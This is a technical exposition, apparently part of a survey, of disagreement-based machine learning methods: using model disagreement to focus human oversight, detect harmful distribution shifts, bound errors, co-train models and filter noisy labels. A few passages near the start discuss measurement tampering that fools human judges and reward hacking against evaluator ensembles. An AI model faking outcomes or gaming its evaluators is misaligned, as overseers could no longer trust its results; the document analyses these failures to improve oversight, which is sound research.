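People can't check everything a capable AI system does, so their time is better used on cases where plausible versions of its goal give different answers. Where every version gives the same answer, choosing between them makes no difference. This is the main argument for using disagreement in oversight, and very few cases may be enough. One comparison was enough in CoinRun, and Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels to choose a DivDis head. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so choosing among 16 goals takes at least four answers.

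The idea is much older than these methods. In 1992, Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, which selects inputs for labeling when several models that fit the existing labels disagree on them. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used a similar rule to learn goals from human preferences. They asked people to compare the pairs of video clips on which an ensemble of reward models differed most, as a commenter on Armstrong's post noted.

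Query by committee selects cases but doesn't train the models to disagree, so it can miss a goal that no member has learned. A related algorithm avoids this by keeping every classifier in a fixed family that fits the labels so far. It asks for a new label only if two of them disagree. *Activized Learning* (2011) traces the algorithm to David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner in 1994. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) explains that if the family contains a perfect classifier, the final classifier is right on every input the algorithm has processed, including those it never asked about. The perfect classifier always stays in the set, so any label the whole set agrees on must be right.

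Agreement among a few trained networks doesn't give this guarantee. If all five reward models in the CoinRun example have learned "go right", they agree and are wrong, even though "get the coin" also fits their training data. Considering every candidate would be impractical for large networks, because the candidates would disagree on nearly every new input and a person would have to label nearly everything. Training for disagreement is a compromise that is meant to find a few distinct candidates, but agreement among them doesn't prove that they are right.

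### When a person's choice is enough

A person's choice can identify the intended goal only if the models can learn that goal from the data. In CoinRun the coin is visible in the images, and exploring levels with randomly placed coins gave ACE a chance to distinguish the coin from the right-hand end of the level. In another of Roger and colleagues' datasets, models judge whether a program is correct, given a description and some test cases. Even models trained on the true answers did poorly, which Roger and colleagues give as the main reason every method scored low. Asking a person to choose between such models would not help much.

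The intended goal must also be among the candidates. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their agents were heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than just going right. Their tests favoured "go right", but a method could have produced only these two goals and left out the intended one, the coin. A person would then have to choose between two wrong goals, and choosing the better one might look like a success. Letting the person reject both would help. So would checking a random sample of cases where the models agree, since disagreements can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

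Finally, the person must be able to judge the disputed cases. Suppose someone is right about each case 90% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of three answers will be right about the goal 97% of the time. But if faked outcomes fool the person 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 35% of the time, and adding more answers lowers that figure. Measurement tampering is likely to produce the second situation, because the faked outcomes are among the cases that people don't understand.

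Models can also disagree about a case for reasons unrelated to the goal. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a protocol that trains a language model on the prompts where automated judges disagree most. The paper warns that these prompts may simply be longer or produce replies that get cut off. The protocol therefore includes a comparison group with similar initial scores, chosen without regard to disagreement, to check whether any benefit comes just from training on harder prompts.

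When nobody can judge the disputed cases, an agent can pursue the average of the candidate goals, as the prudent ACE agent did, or be penalized for entering states where reward models disagree. Neither approach identifies the right goal. Averaging works best when one plan can serve both goals, and gives no guidance when the goals require opposite actions and have equal weight.

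## Training a model to disagree as a test of reliability

A model trained to disagree can be useful even if nobody deploys it. Suppose a classifier already in use is given a batch of new, unlabelled images. Someone trains a second model, called a critic, to fit the training labels while disagreeing with the classifier on the new images. If the critic succeeds, the labels were not enough to determine the answers for those images, and the classifier's answers there are partly due to chance. If it fails, the rules it could have learned from the labels all give much the same answers as the classifier.

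With the coloured digits, for example, a critic that uses shape can disagree with a colour-based network about the green 3s and red 8s. The result of the test is the amount of disagreement, so nobody has to decide which model is right, as they would with D-BAT or DivDis.

### An alarm for harmful shifts

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built an alarm on this idea and named it the Detectron. Their critic, a "constrained disagreement classifier", starts as a copy of the deployed classifier $f$ and trains to minimise

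$$\sum_{\text{labelled}}\text{loss of the critic}+\lambda\sum_{\text{new}}\text{disagreement loss},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of new inputs. The weight λ comes from a counting argument. If fitting one label is worth 1 and contradicting $f$ on one new input is worth λ, then contradicting $f$ on all $n$ new inputs is worth $n/(n+1)$, which is still less than one label. The critic therefore has little to gain from disagreement that costs it accuracy on the labelled data. An earlier theoretical algorithm, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020, achieved the same priority by copying the whole training set as many times as it had examples.

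A second critic then trains on the new inputs where the first still agreed with $f$, and so on, up to five critics. The disagreement rate is the share of new inputs on which at least one critic disagrees with $f$.

This rate means little by itself, because a large network can learn to contradict $f$ on almost anything, including familiar data. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore run the same procedure 100 times on held-out familiar data, using $n$ inputs each time, and set a threshold that only 5% of these runs exceed. For example, if 95 of the 100 runs produce at most 8 disagreements on 20 inputs, the test flags a set of 20 new inputs that produces 9. A second version of the test averages the probabilities of $f$ and the critics and measures the entropy of the result, instead of counting disagreements.

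They tested the alarm on three shifts that all made the deployed classifier worse. Accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on a newer collection of similar photographs, and from 93% to 81% on tissue images from another hospital. For heart disease, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.70 on patients from other databases. The table shows how often each method detected the shift in 100 random samples, with each method set to a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar data. The seven earlier methods include the ordinary ensemble.

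| Task | New inputs | Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | Best of seven earlier methods | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 23% | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Photographs | 20 | 40% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 10% | 42% | 97% | 97% |
| Tissue images | 20 | 11% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 13% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
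| Heart disease | 10 | 2% | 15% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart disease | 20 | 0% | 51% | 57% | 88% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 32% | 98% | 82% | 100% |

Training for disagreement made the largest difference on the tissue images, where independently trained networks rarely disagreed enough to reveal the shift, but critics revealed it almost every time from ten images. On the photographs, the gains with 10 and 20 images were within the margin of error. The best earlier method varied from task to task, so a user would not have known which to pick.

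As Ginsberg and colleagues added critics on the photographs, accuracy rose on the images that no critic had contradicted, so the critics tended to contradict $f$ where it was wrong.

### What an alarm means

The test depends on stopping the critics' training in time. With 100 photographs, the gap between disagreement on new data and disagreement on familiar data was largest after about 50 training batches. It then shrank because the critics eventually disagreed with $f$ on nearly everything in both sets. Ginsberg and colleagues stop training a critic when its accuracy on familiar validation data drops by more than 5%, and they suggest choosing a training budget that produces disagreement on about half of the familiar sample.

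Models that are too simple cause the opposite failure. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is a curve, but the classifier and its critics can only represent straight boundaries. The straight boundaries that fit the labels may all classify distant inputs the same way, so no critic disagrees with the classifier even where it is wrong.

An alarm also doesn't prove that the classifier is making mistakes. If the deployed network had learned shape, a critic could fit every label by using colour and then contradict the network on every green 3. The alarm would go off even though the network was right. Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if models that do well on familiar data disagree more on the new data, so this shift would count as harmful. Their definition is sensible for someone who doesn't know which rule the network learned, but it makes "harmful" mean something closer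 to "risky".

The shortcut that caused problems for D-BAT, reversing the answers on digits with thicker strokes, can also cause false alarms. Calibration on familiar data can't correct for this, because the familiar digits don't have thick strokes. All three shifts in the main experiments lowered performance, so those results don't show how often a harmless shift would set off the alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that a false alarm might lead a hospital to withhold a useful model from a group of patients, and they advise collecting more varied training data instead of relying on the test.

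### Detecting classes that training left out

The Detectron gives one result for a whole batch. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) looks for the individual images that belong to an unknown class, such as X-rays of a new disease, by training an ensemble to disagree only on those images. The method starts with a trained classifier and an unlabelled batch that mixes known and unknown classes. Each member of the ensemble is a copy of the classifier, trained further on the correctly labelled data and the whole unlabelled batch. Every image in the batch gets the same made-up label, which differs from one member to the next.

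Suppose the classifier has been trained to tell 3s from 8s, and the batch also contains some 5s. One copy trains with every image in the batch labelled "3", and another with every image labelled "8". Nothing in the correctly labelled data contradicts either label for the 5s, so the two copies soon disagree on them. But labelling one of the batch's 3s "8" conflicts with all the correctly labelled 3s that look like it, so the second copy can fit that label only by memorising the image.

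Networks usually memorise wrong labels late in training, so training can stop before that happens. Once a copy starts classifying the unlabelled 3s as 8s, it also gets some 3s in the validation data wrong. Țifrea and colleagues therefore stop training each copy when its validation accuracy is highest. In one run on photographed house numbers, where 0 to 4 were the known digits and 5 to 9 the new ones, accuracy peaked after seven passes through the data. They prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network when the data fall into clusters of similar size. But in their experiments, the method also worked when the new classes were much smaller than the known ones.

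For $K$ members, the score of an image is the average distance between their probabilities:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac12\sum_c\big|p_i(c)-p_j(c)\big|.$$

If one copy gives a 5 a 0.95 probability of being a "3" and the other gives it 0.10, its score is 0.85. If the two probabilities for an actual 3 are 0.98 and 0.90, its score is only 0.08.

The table gives AUROCs for telling new classes from known ones when both come from the same dataset. The third column is for a simple classifier that Țifrea and colleagues also trained to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones.

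| Known and new classes | Ordinary ensemble | Labelled against unlabelled | Best earlier method | Regularised disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 5 and 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 and 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 and 50 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The method that did better on the house numbers was given the share of the batch that was new, which a user wouldn't normally know. On a benchmark of medical images with unseen diseases, the average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method.

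These scores still produce many false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that catches 95% of the new images also flags 43% of the familiar ones, compared with 61% for an ordinary ensemble. The method also needs at least a few examples of each new class in the batch. The members have to train on that batch first, so the method can't score images one by one as they arrive.

### From the greatest disagreement to an error bound

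Neither method estimates how many of the classifier's answers are wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a critic to put an upper limit on that number. They define the disagreement discrepancy of two models as their disagreement on new data minus their disagreement on familiar data:

$$\Delta(h,h')=\mathrm{Dis}_{\text{new}}(h,h')-\mathrm{Dis}_{\text{familiar}}(h,h').$$

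Since a classifier's error is its disagreement with the true labelling rule $y^*$,

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{new}}(h)=\mathrm{Err}_{\text{familiar}}(h)+\Delta(h,y^*).$$

Computing the last term requires labels for the new data. But if a critic $c$ has at least as large a discrepancy as $y^*$, replacing $y^*$ with $c$ turns the equation into an upper bound. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of familiar images, and such a critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar images and 30% of new ones. The discrepancy is 30% − 2% = 28%, so the error on new images is at most 5% + 28% = 33%, before allowing for sampling error.

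The full bound adds a margin for finite samples. It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the assumption about the critic is true:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{new}}(h)\le\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\text{familiar}}(h)+\hat\Delta(h,c)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}},$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of familiar and new images, and the hats mark quantities measured on those samples. With 5,000 images of each kind and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.05 and the bound in the example is 38%. With only 68 new images, as in the smallest test sets that Rosenfeld and Garg used, the margin is 0.19 and the bound is 52%.

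Rosenfeld and Garg's bound depends on how flexible the critic is. It allows only linear critics, which compute weighted sums of the classifier's internal features or output scores, whereas the bound behind D-BAT allows any model that fits the labels. Linear critics are too limited to contradict the classifier everywhere, but they might also be too limited to contradict it as much as the true labels do. The argument for assuming otherwise is that training selects the critic for the largest possible discrepancy with $h$, whereas nobody chose the true labels to contradict $h$.

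The tests covered 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. ATC, the comparison method in the last row, estimates error from the classifier's confidence.

| Method | Average distance from the true error | Shifts on which the true error was within the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on internal features | 0.281 | 100% |
| Critic on output scores | 0.150 | 98.9% |
| Critic on output scores, no margin | 0.083 | 75.6% |
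| ATC | 0.067 | 30.0% |

The critic's 98.9% success rate is consistent with δ = 0.01, but its estimate is loose, about 15 points from the true error on average. Adding a fixed amount to every ATC estimate gives ATC the same average distance from the true error and raises its coverage to 94.4% of shifts, which closes much of the gap. When the adjusted ATC estimate is too low, however, it falls short by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the critic.

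Rosenfeld and Garg also used the true labels to check afterwards whether the assumption held. Among shifts with at least 500 test images, they could establish with near certainty that it held in 55.7% of cases when the critics used features and in 25.7% when the critics used output scores. In the other cases, they could not determine whether it held.

They predicted that the bound would be less reliable for networks trained with domain-adversarial methods. These methods adjust a network's features so that familiar and new data look alike. This also limits the discrepancy that any linear critic on those features can reach, which makes the critic's disagreement a poor measure of error. For these networks, the bound from output scores held for only 75% of shifts.

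A perfect shortcut could cause the same failure without any special training. If a colour network's output scores depend only on colour, a linear critic on those scores can't distinguish a green 3 from a green 8. To fit the training labels, it must label both as 8, so it always agrees with the network and the discrepancy is zero, even though the network is wrong on half of the randomly coloured digits. A critic on internal features might do better if those features still contain shape. None of the 11 datasets had a deliberately added perfect shortcut, so the 98.9% is weak evidence about this case.

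### Losses that stand in for disagreement

Even if some critic meets the assumption, training may not find it. All these methods, like D-BAT, minimise a surrogate loss, and a bad surrogate can fall steadily while the critic contradicts very few predictions.

In 2020, Ching-Yao Chuang and colleagues trained a critic to disagree with a classifier by maximising the critic's cross-entropy on the classifier's answers, which training usually minimises. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single input can outweigh all the others. The table compares two critics on three images, each with two possible answers. The first three columns give the probability each critic assigns to the classifier's answer, so a value below 0.5 means the critic disagrees.

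| | Image a | Image b | Image c | Answers that differ | Average cross-entropy, to maximise | Average of −ln(1 − p), to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Second critic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 1 | 4.68 | 1.54 |

The first critic contradicts the classifier on all three images and the second on only one, but maximising cross-entropy strongly favours the second. Making the second critic's last probability a thousand times smaller would add another 2.3 to its average cross-entropy without changing any of its answers.

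The loss in the last column ranks the critics correctly. It is ordinary cross-entropy with the label flipped, and $p$ is the probability the critic gives to the classifier's answer. Like D-BAT's agreement loss, it has a minimum of zero, so disagreeing more strongly on an image that the critic already contradicts lowers the loss very little. The gradients also differ. When the critic agrees with a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its score has a size of 0.01 if cross-entropy is maximised and 0.99 if the flipped loss is used. Maximising cross-entropy therefore changes the score most on images where the critic already disagrees.

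With more than two possible answers, there is no single label to flip to. If $y$ is the classifier's answer out of $K$ and $s_c$ is the critic's score for answer $c$, the main replacements are:

| Source | Disagreement loss |
|---|---|
| Pagliardini and colleagues (D-BAT) | $-\ln\big(1-p(y)\big)$ |
| Ginsberg and colleagues | $-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\ne y}\ln p(c)$ |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | $\log_2\Big(1+\exp\big(s_y-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq y}s_c\big)\Big)$ |

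Suppose a critic choosing among ten answers gives the classifier's answer, $y$, a probability of 0.2 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, about 0.09 each. The critic still agrees with the classifier, because $y$ is its top answer. Yet the D-BAT loss is only 0.22, and Ginsberg and colleagues' loss is 2.42, not far above its minimum of 2.20. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is 1.70. It can't fall below 1 on any example where the critic agrees, so a low average loss guarantees that the critic's top answer often differs from the classifier's.

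In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, maximising cross-entropy found far less discrepancy than either alternative they tested. Their loss beat D-BAT's by a small but statistically significant amount, although D-BAT's did very well on some shifts. They suggest training a critic with each loss when there is enough held-out data, keeping the better critic, and measuring its discrepancy on separate data.

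Marchant and colleagues proved in 2025 that minimising either Ginsberg and colleagues' loss or Rosenfeld and Garg's loss together with cross-entropy on familiar data doesn't always maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible critic. The problem arises where familiar and new data overlap. Suppose one type of image is twice as common in the new data as in the familiar data, and there are ten possible answers. The best critic would contradict the classifier on that type, because doing so raises disagreement more on new data than on familiar data. But if the two parts of the objective have equal weight, Ginsberg and colleagues' loss leads the critic to give the classifier's answer a probability of 1/3 and each other answer about 0.07, so it still agrees. It would disagree only if the type were more than nine times as common in the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg's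 loss works in this example but fails when the type is only slightly more common in the new data.

Marchant and colleagues designed a disagreement loss that provably avoids this flaw when combined with cross-entropy. It gave a larger discrepancy than the earlier losses in almost 80% of the settings they tested and detected harmful shifts more often. The proof applies to critics that can represent any function, so it doesn't cover real networks or linear critics.

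### When the critic is too weak

A poor loss, too little training or too few features makes a critic find less disagreement than exists, so the deployed model looks safer than it is. In the earlier example, the bound was 33% before the margin. If the critic had reached a discrepancy of 0.10 instead of 0.28, the bound would have been 15%, even if the true error were 30%. A large discrepancy therefore deserves more trust than a small one. A critic that fits the labels and contradicts the classifier is direct evidence that the labels allow another answer, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

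Rosenfeld and Garg reduce this risk by training critics with several starting points and settings, then keeping the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. To look for warning signs, they also gave critics fewer and fewer of the classifier's features. The bound fell and eventually became invalid for many shifts. Around that point, the critics also took longer to match the classifier on familiar data. A score based on this slowdown roughly tracked how tight the bound was, and it needs no labels from the new data.

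Calibration only partly protects the Detectron against a weak critic. Such a critic disagrees little on familiar data too, so the threshold drops and the false-alarm rate stays near 5%. But the difference in disagreement between familiar and new data may then be too small to detect, and the test may miss shifts that a better critic would reveal.

### A version for models that are not retrained

Recent tabular models such as TabPFN and TabICL make it harder to train a critic in the usual way, because they have no task-specific training run for the critic to repeat. They learn from millions of artificial datasets in advance, then take a table of labelled examples as input and predict the answers for new rows without changing their parameters. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes only the model's decoder, its last part, for a few steps. The decoder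 has to fit a small set of labelled rows, called the anchor, while moving away from the original model's answers on a new batch.

Their method, CALD, measures how well the decoder still fits the anchor instead of counting disagreements. If the new rows resemble the anchor rows, changing the answers for one spoils the answers for the other, so the loss on the anchor stays high. If the new rows are different, the two aims hardly conflict and the anchor loss falls. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the anchor loss is unusually low compared with $K$ earlier runs on familiar batches. With a threshold that a share α of those runs fall below, the probability of a false alarm is at most

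$$\alpha+\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

For α = 0.05 and 99 calibration runs, this limit is 6%. It applies to batches from an unchanged distribution, and only if the settings are fixed in advance.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets that included both harmful and harmless shifts. They report that it matched or beat 15 other methods on the harmful shifts and was much less prone to false alarms on the harmless ones. But for the main comparison, they chose the learning rate for each case using data they already knew was shifted. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover that procedure, and a real user wouldn't have such data.

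They also prove that the anchor loss is lower on average under a severe enough shift, but the shifts in their tests were too mild to meet the theorem's condition on any of the ten datasets where they estimated it. Still, on nine of the ten, fitting the anchor and changing the model's answers conflicted less on shifted data than on familiar data, which is the mechanism behind the proof. Where this difference was weakest or reversed, the anchor loss hardly distinguished shifted batches from familiar ones.

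## Training models to agree

The last section described critics that search for disagreement to measure how far to trust a classifier. Other methods train models to agree by penalizing disagreement on unlabelled data. This helps only if the models rarely make the same mistakes, because the penalty has no effect on an error they share.

### Co-training

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) consider inputs that come in two parts, or views. Their example is recognising the home pages of university courses, where one view is the text of a page and the other is the text of the links that point to it. They assume that either view alone would be enough to classify a page, given enough labels. They train a separate model on each view.

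Suppose every course page in a small labelled set happens to contain the word "Monday". The rule "a page that mentions Monday is a course page" fits the labels but is wrong on many other pages. People who write links don't know which pages mention Monday, so no rule about link text can match this one on the unlabelled pages. Requiring the model that reads pages to agree with the model that reads link text on those pages therefore eliminates the Monday rule without more labels.

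The argument depends on the views being independent once the label is known:

$$\Pr[x_1,x_2\mid y]=\Pr[x_1\mid y]\,\Pr[x_2\mid y],$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two views and $y$ is the label. Among course pages, for example, the words on a page must reveal nothing about the words in its links. If the first model labels pages for the second, its mistakes then look like random noise to the second model. When the first model is right on 70% of the pages of each kind, 70% of the labels attached to any particular link text are right, so the second model can learn the correct answer by following the majority. Blum and Mitchell prove that, under this condition, a model only slightly better than guessing is enough to start the process, provided that the second model's task can be learned from noisy labels.

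Independence also means that the share of unlabelled inputs on which the two models disagree is an upper limit on their error. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) describes this 2001 result by Sanjoy Dasgupta, Michael Littman and David McAllester. In a simple case, if both models err at a rate ε below one half and their errors are independent, they disagree at a rate of $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is never less than ε. If each model errs on 10% of inputs, for example, they disagree on 18%.

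This guarantee does not hold without independence. In the coloured digits example, suppose one network sees only the top half of each digit and the other sees only the bottom half. Either half shows whether a loop is closed, so each view is sufficient, but both networks learn colour because it is easier. The table shows their answers on new digits in random colours.

| New image | Network for the top half | Network for the bottom half | True digit |
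|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Green 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Green 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Red 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The networks never disagree, yet each is wrong on half of the images. The two halves of a digit always share a colour, which violates the independence condition. If each half had its own random colour, the networks would disagree on half of the images, and a penalty on disagreement would push them to rely on shape.

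In their experiment, Blum and Mitchell gave the models 12 labelled web pages, three of them course pages, and several hundred unlabelled ones. In each of 30 rounds, each model labelled the four pages it was most confident about and added them to a shared training set. The algorithm therefore encourages agreement indirectly, by having each model learn from the other's answers. Averaged over five runs, the error rates were:

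| Classifier | 12 labelled pages only | Co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link text | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Answering "no" to every page would give an error of 22%. The link model gained little, perhaps because links contain so few words.

Blum and Mitchell doubted that real views are fully independent. If they were, only four pairs of rules could agree on every page: the correct pair, its reverse, the pair that always answers "yes", and the pair that always answers "no". A slight initial lean towards the correct pair would then be enough to find it, which seemed too good to be true. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) lists weaker conditions under which co-training also works, and *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends the original guarantee to views that depend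 on each other. *CURL* (2015) cites a proof that co-training can work even with a single view, if the two classifiers differ from each other more than they err.

### A game over shared features

Many inputs don't divide into two useful views. Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead give two classifiers the same features and create the disagreement on purpose before removing it. A shared network, the generator, turns each image into features, and two small classifiers with different random starts predict the label from them. The labelled images come from one source, such as photographs of house numbers, and the unlabelled ones from another, such as handwritten digits. Training repeats three steps:

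1. The generator and both classifiers train on the labelled images.
2. With the generator fixed, the classifiers train to disagree on the unlabelled images while still fitting the labels.
3. With the classifiers fixed, the generator trains to remove their disagreement.

For $K$ possible answers, the disagreement is the average difference between the two classifiers' probabilities:

$$d(p_1,p_2)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K|p_1(k)-p_2(k)|.$$

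If a new digit can only be a 3 or an 8, and one classifier gives 3 a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.2, then $d=0.7$. In the second step, disagreement grows mostly on images whose features are unlike those of the labelled images, because the labels don't determine the answers for those images. The third step changes these features until both classifiers give the same answer. Without the second step, the classifiers could stay so similar that the generator would have no disagreement to reduce.

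The gains were large. These are accuracies on the unlabelled source, with four generator updates per round, the best of the three settings that Saito and colleagues report:

| Labelled images | New images | Labelled images only | Maximum classifier discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 67.1% | 96.2% |
| Computer-generated traffic signs | Real traffic signs | 85.1% | 94.4% |
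| Computer-generated objects | Photographs of objects | 52.4% | 71.9% |

On the objects, a domain-adversarial method, which ignores the classes when matching features, reached 57.4%.

Saito and colleagues base the method on a bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{new}}(h)\le \mathrm{Err}_{\text{familiar}}(h)+D+\lambda.$$

Here $D$ is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers, between a pair's rate of disagreement on new data and its rate on familiar data. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any one classifier can reach on the two kinds of data. The first step of the method lowers the first term, and the game between classifiers and generator lowers $D$. Training can't lower λ directly, because that would require labels for the new data.

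The method fails on a perfect spurious feature. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that in the first step, simplicity bias makes the generator discard the harder feature, so the later steps have no useful features to work with. With the coloured digits, the features would contain only colour. The two classifiers would then always agree, like the linear critics in the last section, and the generator would have no disagreement to remove. The first two terms of the bound would be zero, but any rule based on colour that fits the training labels is wrong on half of the randomly coloured digits, so λ would be 0.5, which is also the true error.

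Keeping shape in the features might not help either. The second step could then produce a colour classifier and a shape classifier, the pair that D-BAT is designed to find. The third step would remove their disagreement. Dropping either feature would achieve this, since the other still fits the labels, and simplicity bias would again favour keeping colour.

### Choosing examples when some labels are wrong

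Disagreement can also determine which labelled examples a network learns from. This is useful when some labels are wrong, as in data collected automatically from the web. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images in a two-class task have been given the wrong label at random, and a network classifies 980 of the images correctly. Its answers differ from the labels on about 116 images, and on 98 of those the label is wrong. Training the network to match the labels on those 116 images would therefore mostly make it worse.

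In *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017) train two networks and update them only on examples where their answers differ. The label still determines the direction of each update, but not whether it happens. If wrong labels are random, they make up about 10% of the labels on the disputed images too, whereas they made up 84% of the corrections in the example above.

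They tested this on photographs of faces labeled by sex, which was guessed from each person's name. With ordinary training, the average of the accuracies for men and women peaked at 92.2% and ended at 88.9%. With updates only on disagreements, it peaked at 93.6% and ended at 92.2%, so the rule slowed the damage from wrong labels but did not stop it.

This method has the same weakness as co-training. When both networks give the same wrong answer, neither updates, even if the label is right. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that on some simple data with no wrong labels, two randomly initialized linear classifiers will probably end up with an error of at least one eighth. They start out giving the same wrong answer on about a quarter of the inputs and can never correct it. In the face experiment, both networks therefore trained in the ordinary way for the first 5,000 of 30,000 steps.

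Selecting disputed examples doesn't filter out wrong labels, which matters more when half of all labels are wrong. Co-teaching, a 2018 method, instead selects examples with low loss. Networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, so the labels on these examples are probably correct. Each of two networks picks low-loss examples for the other to learn from, so that neither keeps reinforcing its own selection mistakes. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) found in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* that the two networks gradually become alike, which removes the advantage of having two. Their method, Co-teaching+, first discards every example on which the networks agree, then has them exchange low-loss examples from the rest.

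The table gives their accuracies on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Updates on disagreements only | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all classes | 35.6% | 36.3% | 45.6% | 47.7% |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 19.6% | 22.6% | 37.1% | 41.2% |
| 45%, each class mislabelled as one similar class | 26.1% | 26.1% | 27.4% | 26.5% |

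Most of the improvement came from selecting examples by their loss. Disagreement added two to four points when the wrong labels were spread over all classes, and nothing when they followed a pattern. Even for these gains, Co-teaching+ had to train as plain Co-teaching, without disagreement, for the first half of the run.

*Combating noisy labels by agreement* (2020) takes the opposite position. Its method, JoCoR, trains two networks $f$ and $g$ together and penalises disagreement between them:

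$$(1-\lambda)\big(\text{loss of }f+\text{loss of }g\big)+\lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,g)+\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f)\big).$$

Both networks then learn from the examples on which this sum is small. As *On the Effects of Different Types of Label Noise* (2022) explains, the method assumes that two networks will agree on most correctly labelled examples but seldom on wrongly labelled ones. Suppose a 3 is labelled "8", and one network has begun to memorise the wrong label, giving "8" a probability of 0.6, while the other still gives it 0.1. The first network's loss is only 0.51, but the two KL terms add up to 1.30, so the example stands out. For a correctly labelled digit with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, they add up to 0.04. JoCoR trained successfully on four image collections with both slight and extreme noise. In ablation tests, which remove one part of a method at a time, training for agreement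 worked better than training without it.

Co-teaching+ and JoCoR differ less than the terms "disagreement" and "agreement" suggest. Co-teaching+ has no term in its loss that rewards disagreement, and when both networks learn from the label of an example they disagree on, they tend to end up agreeing on it. Both methods also select examples with low loss. They differ mainly in how they use the second network. Co-teaching+ uses it as a second filter that makes different mistakes, which helps only while the networks remain different. JoCoR uses it to check the first network's answers, which helps as long as wrong labels affect the two networks differently.

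Both papers also appeal to co-training, and each uses one half of it. Co-training trains two models to agree, but gives them separate views so that their errors differ. When two networks are given the same whole image, only their random starts make their errors differ. This may be enough when wrong labels are random, because they follow no rule that both networks could learn. If every green 3 were labeled "8", both networks would learn that rule early, with low loss and full agreement, and neither method would detect the wrong labels.

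### Rewarding the majority answer

Language models can be trained for agreement with themselves. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on the questions of a test without seeing the answers. It writes many responses to each question, and the most common final answer serves as the label. A response $y$ then earns the reward

$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if its answer matches the majority}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

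This trains the model to be consistent, because a model that always gives the same answer earns the full reward whether or not the answer is right. The "members" are samples from one model answering the same question, so their errors are even less independent than those of two separately trained networks.

It can still raise accuracy, because on many questions a model's most common answer is right even though many of its individual responses are wrong. Suppose a test has ten questions, each with one tempting wrong answer. The model is right 60% of the time on seven of them and 40% of the time on the other three. With 25 responses per question, the majority is right with a probability of 85% on each of the seven, but only 15% on each of the three. If training continues until the model always gives the answer that was more common at the start, and practice on one question doesn't affect the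 others, the result is:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the seven questions | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the three questions | 40% | 0% |
| Accuracy on all ten | 54% | 70% |
| Chance that two responses disagree | 48% | 0% |

Training raises accuracy by 16 points, but the model stops giving the right answers to three questions. Before training, the disagreement rate of 48% is a good estimate of the error rate of 46%. After training, the disagreement rate is 0%, although 30% of the model's answers are wrong.

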